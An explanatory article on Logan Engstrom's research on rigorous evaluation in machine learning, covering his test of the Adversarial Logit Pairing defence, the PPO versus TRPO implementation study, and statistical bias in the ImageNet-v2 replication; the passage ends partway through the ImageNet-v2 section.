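# Logan Engstrom on rigorous evaluation in deep learning

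## Engstrom's work and his test of Adversarial Logit Pairing

Logan Engstrom is a machine learning researcher trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science there, according to his MIT School of Engineering profile. He then wrote a master's thesis, *Understanding the landscape of adversarial robustness* (2019), and went on to doctoral work under Aleksander Mądry. His homepage describes him as a final-year PhD student.

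Several of Engstrom's papers test whether a number that other researchers had accepted means what they thought it did. In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, who contributed equally, attacked a published defence for image classifiers in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. In 2020, Engstrom and Andrew Ilyas were joint first authors of two papers, one comparing the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and TRPO and the other statistically auditing ImageNet-v2, a re-created test set. Their work on data attribution, which estimates how particular training examples affect a model, runs from *Datamodels* (2022), where Sam Park was a third joint first author, to the method MAGIC (2025).

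The common theme is an interpretation of these papers, in which Engstrom and his co-authors jointly express their views on evidence. His homepage does not describe such a research programme. Outside these papers, the closest thing to a statement of it is in *Data Attribution at Scale* (Ilyas, Georgiev and colleagues, 2024), tutorial notes that Engstrom co-wrote. One chapter, *Scaling to deep learning*, warns readers not to judge attribution scores by human inspection or visual similarity.

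An image classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers fit the parameters on a training set of labelled examples, then evaluate the classifier on a separate test set. Accuracy is the share of test examples that it labels correctly. The loss measures how bad an output is on one example, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and training consists of many small parameter changes that lower the loss. A benchmark is a shared test with a scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their models. The best known in computer vision is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

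### How an attacker builds an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. The limit is part of the threat model, the description of what an attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. Here the attacker has full access to the classifier's parameters (a "white-box" attack) and may change each colour value in the image by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit is called an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $\epsilon = 16/255$. It caps the size of each change but not the number of changes, so the attacker may alter all 12,288 values in a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels.

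An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which the evaluator often picks at random. This is harder, so an attack that can do it is stronger. A classifier that resists only targeted attacks has therefore met a lower standard than one that also resists untargeted attacks.

In his thesis, Engstrom calls this conventional threat model unrealistic in many respects. Real attackers often lack full access to a model and cannot control exactly what image a camera delivers, and slight changes outside the $\ell_\infty$ bound also fool classifiers. He found models highly vulnerable under these more realistic conditions too. The threat model is still useful for testing a defence whose inventors defined their claim using it.

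The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the same gradient machinery as training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the pixels move:

1. Start at the original image, usually with a small random shift inside the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
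4. Pull any value that has strayed past the limit back to the edge of it.
5. Repeat for a chosen number of steps, and perhaps start again from a different random shift.

The supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) writes the central update as

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big),$$

adapted here to use $L$ for the loss and $\theta$ for the parameters. The image after $t$ steps is $x_t$, its correct label is $y$, the step size is $\alpha$, and "clip" is the pulling back in step 4. For a targeted attack one puts the wanted wrong label in place of $y$ and subtracts the gradient term, which lowers the loss for that label.

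The attack's settings matter a good deal. With a step size of 2 and a limit of 16, a colour value of 100 needs eight steps in one direction to reach its maximum of 116, which leaves only two steps in a ten-step attack. If the gradient near the original image points the wrong way, the attack has few steps left to correct its direction.

### The defence

The most durable defence at the time was the one that Mądry and colleagues had framed as robust optimization. Its objective is

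$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

In the inner problem, an attacker takes each labelled image drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$ and looks for the change $\delta$, within the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, that maximizes the loss. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for parameters that keep this worst loss small on average. In practice, trainers run PGD during training and fit the classifier to the altered images, a method called adversarial training.

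Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed an extension of it in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Logits are the raw scores, one per class, that a classifier computes before it converts them to probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalizes a classifier when the logits for an image differ from the logits for the attacked version of the same image. Their argument was that plain adversarial training asks a model to call an altered cat a cat, and carries no signal that the altered picture belongs with the particular cat picture it came from. Pairing supplies that signal and should push the classifier toward features such as the position of the ears. Engstrom and colleagues write the objective as

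$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(\theta,x),\, f(\theta, x+\delta^*)\big) \Big], \quad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

where $f$ gives the logits, $D$ is a distance between two sets of logits, and $\lambda$ sets how much the pairing counts.

Engstrom and his coauthors name two ways that Adversarial Logit Pairing departs from robust optimization. First, its formula applies the ordinary loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ to clean images, whereas Mądry's objective trains only on images that the attacker has altered. Second, Kannan and colleagues trained with targeted adversarial examples, so the inner search lowered the loss for some wrong label $y_{adv}$ instead of raising the loss for the right one as far as possible. A classifier trained this way never trains on the worst-case images that the objective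 calls for.

The criticism about clean images applies more to the released model than to the method as proposed. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining ALP with training batches of half clean and half adversarial images. Mosbach and colleagues did support the criticism of targeted training, since they found in additional experiments that adversarial training with untargeted examples gave better accuracy under attack.

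### From 27.9% to 0.6%

Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence. They measured this using attacks of at most ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye took the code and pretrained model that the ALP team had published. They first ran the included evaluation script with 100 steps of PGD instead of the default 20, and accuracy dropped significantly. This suggested that the published figure came from an attack that had not converged. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until the loss stopped changing, or for at most 1,000 steps.

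At the perturbation limit of 16/255, with randomly chosen target labels, the attack produced the target label for 98.6% of images. The classifier still labeled 0.6% correctly and gave the remaining 0.8% some other wrong label. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Engstrom and his coauthors reported this figure for completeness, separately from their main result, because the ALP paper had claimed robustness only to targeted attacks. They did not address ALP's separate claims about attackers without access to the model.

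To see why ten or twenty steps of PGD had not been enough, Engstrom and his coauthors plotted the loss around individual test images as a surface. They varied each image along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random pattern of plus and minus ones. The surface was fairly smooth around an ordinarily trained classifier. Around the ALP classifier it was sometimes "bumpier", with a depression close to the original image. PGD makes slow progress on such a surface. In the runs they traced, the attack needed more steps against the ALP model than against the ordinary one, but it still succeeded. At a perturbation size of 16/255, both classifiers ended up at roughly 0% accuracy.

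The critique reports that the ALP team acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said that different, unreleased models had produced the numbers in their paper. The team was investigating those models when the critique came out, and the critique does not take the matter further. The reply has some merit, because the claimed 27.9% and the measured 0.6% come from different networks. The repository with the critique's code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, identifies the attacked network as a ResNet-v2-50 working on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet images, while the 27.9% belongs to InceptionV3. The drop is therefore not purely the effect of a stronger attack. But it is hard to give much weight to a robustness claim that rests on models nobody else can attack, and the released models were the ones offered to anybody who wanted to use or check the method.

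The critique contains a small error that does not affect the 0.6% figure. Its comparison table attributes the 1.5% to Mądry's defence, but in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that figure belongs to an older defence by Kurakin and colleagues, and the Mądry-style baseline scored 3.9%.

### Why a failed attack proves little

The reasoning behind the test applies beyond ALP. A classifier's worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Nobody can measure this directly on a large network because there are far too many permitted changes to try, so an attack tries only some of them. If it finds a change that works, this proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, and anyone can check the result by running the classifier on the altered image. If it finds nothing, either no such change exists or the search stopped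 too early, and the attack's output is the same in both cases. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, which may be lower.

Suppose a classifier labels 750 of 1,000 test images correctly when not under attack. An evaluator runs ten steps of PGD on each image and causes errors on 450 of the 750. The other 300 survive, so the evaluator can truthfully report 30% accuracy under attack. A colleague then runs 1,000 steps from several random starts against the same classifier and causes errors on 740 of the 750, leaving 10, or 1%. The quick attack may also have broken four of those ten through a lucky start. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, so pooling the two attacks would then leave six images, and the worst-case accuracy would be at most 0.6% and possibly zero.

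To get a floor under the number one needs a proof. A certified guarantee shows mathematically that no permitted change alters the label of a given image. If such a method certified two of the six remaining images, the worst-case accuracy would lie between 0.2% and 0.6%:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the attacks tried}.$$

Mosbach and colleagues explained why evaluators in 2018 could seldom rely on certified lower bounds on robustness. The bounds were usually too low to be useful unless training had optimized for them, which could interfere with the defence under evaluation, and the methods did not scale to ImageNet. The ALP paper acknowledged that it had no proof that its defences' true robustness was close to their measured robustness, and that someone might develop attacks against them.

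No number of failed attacks proves that a defence works, but an uncertified defence that holds up as the attack gets much stronger is better supported than one that nobody has pushed. Some did hold up. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, published in December 2018, followed ALP's evaluation protocol at the same limit of 16 and ran PGD for up to 2,000 steps. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 kept 39.2% accuracy, and a version with added layers that clean up the network's internal features kept 42.6%. These figures are also upper bounds, but they were measured against much stronger attacks than ALP's 27.9% was. They also undercut the premise that had motivated ALP, that Mądry's approach fails at the scale of ImageNet.

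### A wider test of the same defence

The critique covered one ALP model on one dataset. Mosbach and colleagues raised this as a limitation and also pointed out that the model had been trained only on clean examples. In October 2018, they reported tests on three datasets. They also tested two methods from the ALP paper that require less computation and that the critique did not cover: clean logit pairing, which pairs the logits of clean images, and logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits. They searched over step sizes and step counts, then restarted the attack many times from random points and kept the most harmful result for each image.

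The methods that needed less computation lost most of their accuracy under stronger attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a classifier trained with logit squeezing went from 70.6% accuracy under default PGD to 5.0% under the strongest attack, which used 10,000 restarts. Histograms of the loss over those restarts help to explain the gap, at least for clean logit pairing, because on some images only a few starting points led to a successful attack. The histograms mark success at a loss of $-\ln(0.1)$, about 2.3. Above that value, the correct digit has a probability below 0.1 and the other nine digits share more than 0.9, so at least one of them must be more probable than the correct digit and the classifier mislabels the image.

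The evidence for ALP itself is more mixed. The table gives their accuracy figures, in percent, on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) under targeted attacks with a limit of 16. "Half" and "full" describe how much of the training data was adversarial.

| Training | No attack | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ALP, released model | 72.0 | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
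| Half adversarial | 46.3 | 25.1 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Half adversarial with ALP | 45.2 | 26.3 | 18.7 | 13.5 |
| Full adversarial | 41.2 | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| Full adversarial with ALP | 37.0 | 25.4 | 19.6 | 16.5 |

In the second row, the network stays fixed and only the attack changes, a comparison that was not possible in the 2018 critique. Accuracy falls from 31.8% to 3.6%. (The result differs from 0.6% because this is another of the released models, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet.) The weak attack also produced the wrong ranking. At ten steps, the released ALP model looks like the most robust of the six, but under the strongest attack every adversarially trained model beats it.

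ALP seems to add something on top of adversarial training. When half of each training batch was adversarial, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet, and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With full adversarial training, the gain on Tiny ImageNet was 0.2 points, or two images out of the 1,000 tested, and accuracy on clean images fell by 4.2 points. On MNIST the same combination did worse than adversarial training alone, 85.7% against 88.0%. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that ALP may give some robustness, though much less than its inventors had claimed. They were not sure even of that, because the gains might come from a distorted loss surface that still defeats their attack. Like the figures in the original table, their figures for accuracy under attack are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, so a difference between two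 of them need not be a difference in worst-case accuracy.

Their strongest attack on Tiny ImageNet needs up to 40,000 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for the default. In *evaluating logit pairing methods*, the repository with their code and models, they note that this takes a lot of computation and invite others to find attacks that break the same models with less. SPSA, a different kind of attack that estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points, was less effective than PGD with many restarts. It reduced the logit-squeezing model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.6%, while PGD reduced it to 1.7%.

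Later work found another use for ALP. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) says that ALP "was bypassed" as a defence, but reports that it made a classifier's predictions markedly more stable under ordinary noise, blur and weather effects. Fine-tuning a model with ALP improved it by 41% on one measure of how often predictions flip as an image changes slightly. No attacker chooses these disturbances, so a model can do well on average under them and still have near-zero accuracy in the worst case.

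Evaluation became more standardized. Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko, Matthias Hein and colleagues built *RobustBench*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard. Andriushchenko and Hein had also worked on the wider ALP test. The benchmark's standard score comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the defender does not tune, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. A defender therefore cannot earn the score with only a ten-step attack. A defence can still resist those four attacks and fail against another, so careful evaluators also write an attack for the specific defence they are testing.

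## Which parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm earn its score

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that correct scores for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the most popular algorithms in reinforcement learning, had been credited to the wrong cause. The dispute over Adversarial Logit Pairing, by contrast, was about whether a score was right.

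In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. In the environments here, the agent controls a simulated robot and earns reward mainly by moving it forward. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The state might be the robot's joint angles and speeds. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

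Policy gradient methods store the policy in a neural network with parameters $\theta$. In each round, they run the current policy (for 2,048 time steps in these experiments) and estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average action in that state. A second network, the value network, estimates this average by predicting the reward to expect from each state. The update then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

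The estimates come from the old policy, so they are a good guide only to policies that behave much like it. The range within which an algorithm relies on them is the trust region. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), imposes one explicitly:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t \hat{A}_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s_t),\, \pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t))\big] \le \delta, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}.$$

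Here $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\delta$ caps its average. Enforcing the cap takes expensive calculations at every update. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective instead:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

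Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and an action with an advantage of 1 had a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability to 0.12 gives a ratio of 1.2 and an objective of 1.2. Raising it to 0.15 gives a ratio of 1.5, but the objective stays at 1.2. If the advantage is −1 instead, raising the probability to 0.15 gives an objective of −1.5, because taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the penalty for making a bad action more likely.

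### The claim for clipping, and a rival explanation

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues reported that PPO beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all of their simulated-robot tasks. They also ran an ablation, an experiment that switches off part of a method to see what it contributes. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. Researchers widely attributed PPO's advantage over TRPO to clipping.

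*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) had already given reason to distrust comparisons of this kind. The researchers ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same settings on HalfCheetah, a running task, and got average scores of 1939, 834 and 205. They also trained ten agents that differed only in their random seed and split them into two groups of five. The difference between the two groups' learning curves was statistically significant. In their own comparison of TRPO and PPO, TRPO had the higher average score on three of four tasks.

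In *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* (2018, later retitled *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues then examined how the algorithms worked internally. With the amount of data standard implementations use, the estimated gradients were often almost uncorrelated with the true gradient, even while the agent improved. The value network's predictions were off by about 50% on new data. Late in PPO's training on a humanoid robot, raising the objective could lower the actual reward. If the algorithms were not working as the theory described, the theory might not explain their scores.

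The 2020 paper offered a specific alternative. Its authors found nine "code-level optimizations" in the standard PPO code that the corresponding TRPO baseline lacked. A code-level optimization is a change to the training algorithm that appears only in the code or as a side detail of the paper. Four of them got the closest study:

- **Value clipping.** The value network's new prediction may not profit from moving far from its previous one, by a rule modelled on PPO's own clip.
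- **Reward scaling.** The code keeps a running discounted sum of rewards, $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum so far.
- **Initialization.** The networks start from orthogonal weight matrices, with a different scale for different layers.
- **Learning rate annealing.** On some tasks the step size shrinks as training goes on.

The other five are reward clipping, observation normalization, observation clipping, hyperbolic tangent activations and a cap on gradient size. The activations may not belong on the list, because Schulman and colleagues described them openly and said their network followed earlier work, including the TRPO paper.

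Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO with every on-off combination of the first four optimizations, which makes $2^4 = 16$ configurations. They tested each configuration on two walking robots, Humanoid and Walker2d, with five random seeds and a separate search for the best learning rate. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each had a significant effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest reward within the settings they searched. Testing every combination matters because one optimization may help only when another is on. Doing this for all nine would have required 512 configurations, and the team said they stopped at four because of limited computing power.

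### Two algorithms, with and without the optimizations

The main experiment separates the effect of the algorithm from that of the code-level optimizations by testing PPO and TRPO with and without them. PPO-M ("minimal") is PPO without the optimizations, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. Each average comes from at least 80 trained agents, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The last row shows PPO-NoClip, which has the optimizations but no clipping.

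| Algorithm | Optimizations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO-M | no | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO | no | 2791 [2709, 2873] | 2043 [1948, 2136] | 586 [576, 596] |
| TRPO+ | yes | 3050 [2976, 3126] | 2466 [2381, 2549] | 1030 [979, 1083] |
| PPO-NoClip | yes | 2867 [2701, 3024] | 2371 [2316, 2424] | 831 [798, 869] |

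In the usual comparison on Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO with its optimizations scores 2513 and plain TRPO scores 2043, and the algorithm gets credit for the whole 470-point gap. But adding the optimizations to TRPO raises its score by 423 points to 2466, and switching from there to PPO adds only 47. In the other order, switching from plain TRPO to plain PPO adds 99 points, and the optimizations then add 371. The optimizations therefore account for 79% to 90% of the gap, depending on the order.

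The paper condenses each column into two measures:

$$\text{AAI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{TRPO+}|,\; |\text{PPO-M} - \text{TRPO}|\},$$
$$\text{ACLI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{PPO-M}|,\; |\text{TRPO+} - \text{TRPO}|\}.$$

Average algorithmic improvement (AAI) and average code-level improvement (ACLI) are both maxima, despite their names. AAI is the largest effect of changing the algorithm with the optimizations kept on or kept off. ACLI is the largest effect of adding the optimizations to either algorithm. On Hopper, changing the algorithm has effects of 47 and 99, so AAI is 99. Adding the optimizations has effects of 371 and 423, so ACLI is 423 (the paper prints 421). AAI and ACLI are 242 and 557 on Walker2d, and 224 and 444 on Humanoid. On all three tasks, ACLI is about twice AAI or more.

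### PPO without clipping

PPO-NoClip tests the accepted explanation by removing the clip. It still had a higher average than PPO-M, which has the clip, on every task. Its interval overlaps with that of full PPO on Hopper and Humanoid, but not on Walker2d, where it scored 425 points less. Engstrom and colleagues wrote that PPO-NoClip "often matches" PPO, which is fair. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) goes too far in calling the two indistinguishable.

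This seems to contradict the score of −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues had found without clipping. The step sizes probably explain much of the difference. The 2017 ablation used a learning rate of 0.0003 for every variant. The 2020 team tuned the learning rate, and PPO-NoClip ended up with policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than full PPO's. Clipping may therefore help mainly by letting an algorithm take large steps safely. The search also changed other settings, so these runs can't show whether this explanation is right.

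Clipping also fails to keep probability ratios within the limit of $1+\epsilon$ that its formula suggests. When the team tracked the largest ratio during PPO training, it repeatedly exceeded that limit. Each round of updates begins with the new policy as a copy of the old one, so every ratio equals one and no term is clipped. The first gradient step is therefore the same as it would be without clipping, and nothing in the objective limits its length. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and that step raises the probability of an action with a positive advantage from 0.10 to 0.14, giving a ratio of 1.4. Clipping now makes that action's term flat, which removes the incentive to raise the ratio further but does not pull it back to 1.2. Later steps that adjust the probabilities of other actions can still raise it, because all actions share the same parameters.

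On Humanoid, the average KL divergence stayed within TRPO's bound for both PPO and PPO-M. It kept rising during training for PPO-M, but for PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Both use the same clipped objective, so PPO's additional optimizations affected the trust region as well as the final score. Learning rate annealing may be part of the reason, because it shrinks the steps and so changes the policy less.

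### How far the conclusion holds

The abstract of *Implementation Matters in Deep RL* (ICLR 2020) attributes "most of PPO's gain" over TRPO to code-level optimizations. The Hopper results support this well. On Walker2d, the share of the gain due to the optimizations depends on whether they are added before or after the switch from TRPO to PPO. PPO leads TRPO by 501 points, and adding the optimizations to TRPO first yields 259 of them, just over half. Switching to plain PPO first lowers the score by 56 points, so the optimizations then account for more than the entire gain.

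The paper also states that, once the optimizations are held fixed, the choice of algorithm does not seem to affect reward significantly, but its results on two tasks contradict this. With the optimizations on, PPO scores 242 points higher than TRPO+ on Walker2d, while TRPO+ scores 224 points higher than PPO on Humanoid, and the intervals don't overlap in either case. Without the optimizations, PPO scores higher than TRPO on Humanoid. The algorithm therefore does matter, but which one is better depends on the task and on whether the optimizations are used. AAI doesn't show which algorithm is better because it takes absolute values.

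Unequal tuning is a more serious problem. The team ran PPO with the standard set of optimizations from its public code but searched over configurations for TRPO+ and PPO-NoClip, explaining that nobody had published a good configuration for those two. They also gave TRPO+ a new optimization, a schedule for its KL limit, as a counterpart to PPO's annealing. Some of TRPO+'s lead on Humanoid may come from this extra search, and the team acknowledges that further tuning might improve PPO too. The published settings list PPO's gradient cap as −1, which presumably means the cap was off, so the PPO runs may not have used all nine optimizations.

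This objection mostly doesn't apply to the comparison of PPO with PPO-M, since neither had its optimizations chosen by search. PPO scores higher by 557, 371 and 132 points on the three tasks, and the intervals don't overlap on any of them. The paper's firmest result is that the optimizations matter a great deal to PPO. They probably also matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, but the evidence for that is weaker, and three simulated robots are a narrow basis for a claim about reinforcement learning in general.

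Engstrom and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to attribute success to particular parts of these algorithms "without careful analysis". They wanted researchers to build modular methods so that others could test each component separately. Like Ilyas and colleagues in 2018, they also called for a move beyond "benchmark-driven evaluation" towards a more detailed understanding of how the methods work. They objected to benchmarks because researchers cannot tell from a final reward whether an algorithm stayed within its trust region or which component was responsible for the reward.

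### Larger ablations

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, a much bigger study that followed within months, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) implemented more than 50 design choices in a single codebase and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. Because they couldn't test every combination, they grouped choices that were likely to interact, sampled random combinations within each group, and compared the 95th percentile of performance for each option. That percentile approximates how well an option does after modest tuning of everything else in its group, so this method avoids some of the unequal tuning in the earlier comparison.

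Several code-level choices again mattered. Observation normalization, one of the five choices that the earlier paper had not ablated separately, was crucial on every task but Hopper. Shrinking the initial weights in the policy network's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, while the rest of the initialization scheme made little difference. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold. Annealing raised scores by 15% on Ant and slightly on three other tasks. The effect was weaker than in the 2020 paper, perhaps because Andrychowicz and colleagues scored agents on their whole learning curve and annealing matters most near the end of training.

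Their results were more favourable to PPO's objective, which did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. V-trace did worse on all five, although its gradient is the same as that of PPO's unclipped objective except for a cap on the ratio. They inferred that keeping the new policy close to the old one is crucial for learning efficiently from limited data. This is a reason not to treat the PPO-NoClip result as proof that clipping is unnecessary. However, the settings outside each group were close to PPO's defaults, which may have favoured PPO, and they did not include TRPO in the comparison.

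In *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), Shengyi Huang and colleagues reproduced PPO's results and catalogued the details needed to do so, explicitly choosing not to add another ablation. Programmers can use the list to reimplement PPO, but not to find out how much each detail contributes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the broader point that "the implementation is part of the algorithm", citing the PPO and TRPO study.

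### Language models and matched baselines

Developers also use PPO and related algorithms to train language models, where an action is the next piece of text. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, examined the code behind OpenAI's first paper on learning from human feedback and again found important details that people often overlook. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing PPO's clipping, which it describes as an approximation to a trust region.

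For reasoning models, researchers now question the tests as well as the training code. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published models under one standard setup. Several were versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open model, that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. Most of these showed no statistically significant gain over the original model, though DeepScaleR was an exception. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions, gave more consistent improvements.

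Chance explains part of the discrepancy. AIME'24, a popular mathematics test, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. The standard deviation of a single run's score across random seeds was 5 to 15 points. Averaging ten independent runs divides this by $\sqrt{10}$, to about 1.6 to 4.7 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, could move accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware could move it by up to 8. If another group ran the baseline under different settings, those settings may therefore explain a measured gain. These tests covered small open models, so they do not show that reinforcement learning fails in larger systems.

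Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu questioned the baseline scores themselves in a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. If a test understates how well the original model does, the training appears to have added more than it did. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), which cites the essay, examines how much of models' gains on subjects outside their reinforcement learning comes from answer format. A model that could already produce the right answer could gain points just by learning to write it where the grader checks for it.

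## Why models score lower on a re-created ImageNet test set

A test set should measure how well a model does on images that played no part in building it. It does this less well when researchers reuse it for years. They try many versions of a model and publish whichever scores best, and the next group builds on that one. Their choices gradually become fitted to the test images, even though nobody trains on them. Researchers can't detect this overfitting from scores on the old test set, because those scores rise whether or not the models do better on new images. One way to check for it is dataset replication, in which researchers collect new images by the original procedure and run existing models on them.

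Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) re-created the ImageNet test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and found that models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new version, ImageNet-v2. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of that drop to how the earlier team chose the new images. They accepted the measured scores but disputed the explanation for them, as they had in their comparison of PPO and TRPO.

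### How ImageNet-v2 came about

ImageNet's creators gathered candidate photographs from sites such as Flickr and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out those showing the right object. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps with Flickr photographs from a similar period. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and selected every one that contained a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it.

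Models do much better on images with high selection frequencies, so a fair comparison needs two test sets with similar frequencies. Recht and colleagues mixed original ImageNet images into the grids to measure their selection frequencies too. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish images had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range. Engstrom and colleagues call this statistic matching and compare it to repeating a drug trial, where the new patients need the same spread of ages as the old ones.

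The new images had an average selection frequency of 73%, against 71% for the originals, so the matching seemed to have worked. But the models' accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the new images, on average. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Chance could not explain the drop, since 10,000 test images give a margin of error of at most about one point. Overfitting also seemed unlikely, because the models kept almost the same ranking and each point gained on ImageNet came with about 1.1 points on ImageNet-v2. If later models had adapted more closely to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, perhaps because of small differences in annotation. When they built another version from the candidate images with the highest selection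 frequencies, averaging 93%, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet.

### Why matching on noisy readings fails

Engstrom and colleagues identified a specific way the new images could end up harder. An image's true selection frequency $s$ is the share of all possible annotators who would select it. Ten annotators give only an estimate $\hat{s}$, which may be too high or too low. These errors average out to zero for any one image, but not across images chosen because of their estimates.

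The paper explains this with an analogy to coins. Pile A contains rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that land heads every time, as those in pile A do. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row, so a pile of 10,240 would yield about ten matches. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair and would average five heads in another ten flips. The first ten flips can't reveal the mistake because they were used to select the coins.

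The Flickr candidates resemble pile B, though less extremely. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter, while the candidate pool contained many images that annotators would rarely select. A high reading on a candidate is therefore more likely to be a lucky overestimate. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of true frequencies behind a reading:

$$p_i(s \mid \hat{s}) = \frac{p_i(s)\, p(\hat{s} \mid s)}{p_i(\hat{s})}, \qquad i \in \{\text{ImageNet}, \text{Flickr}\}.$$

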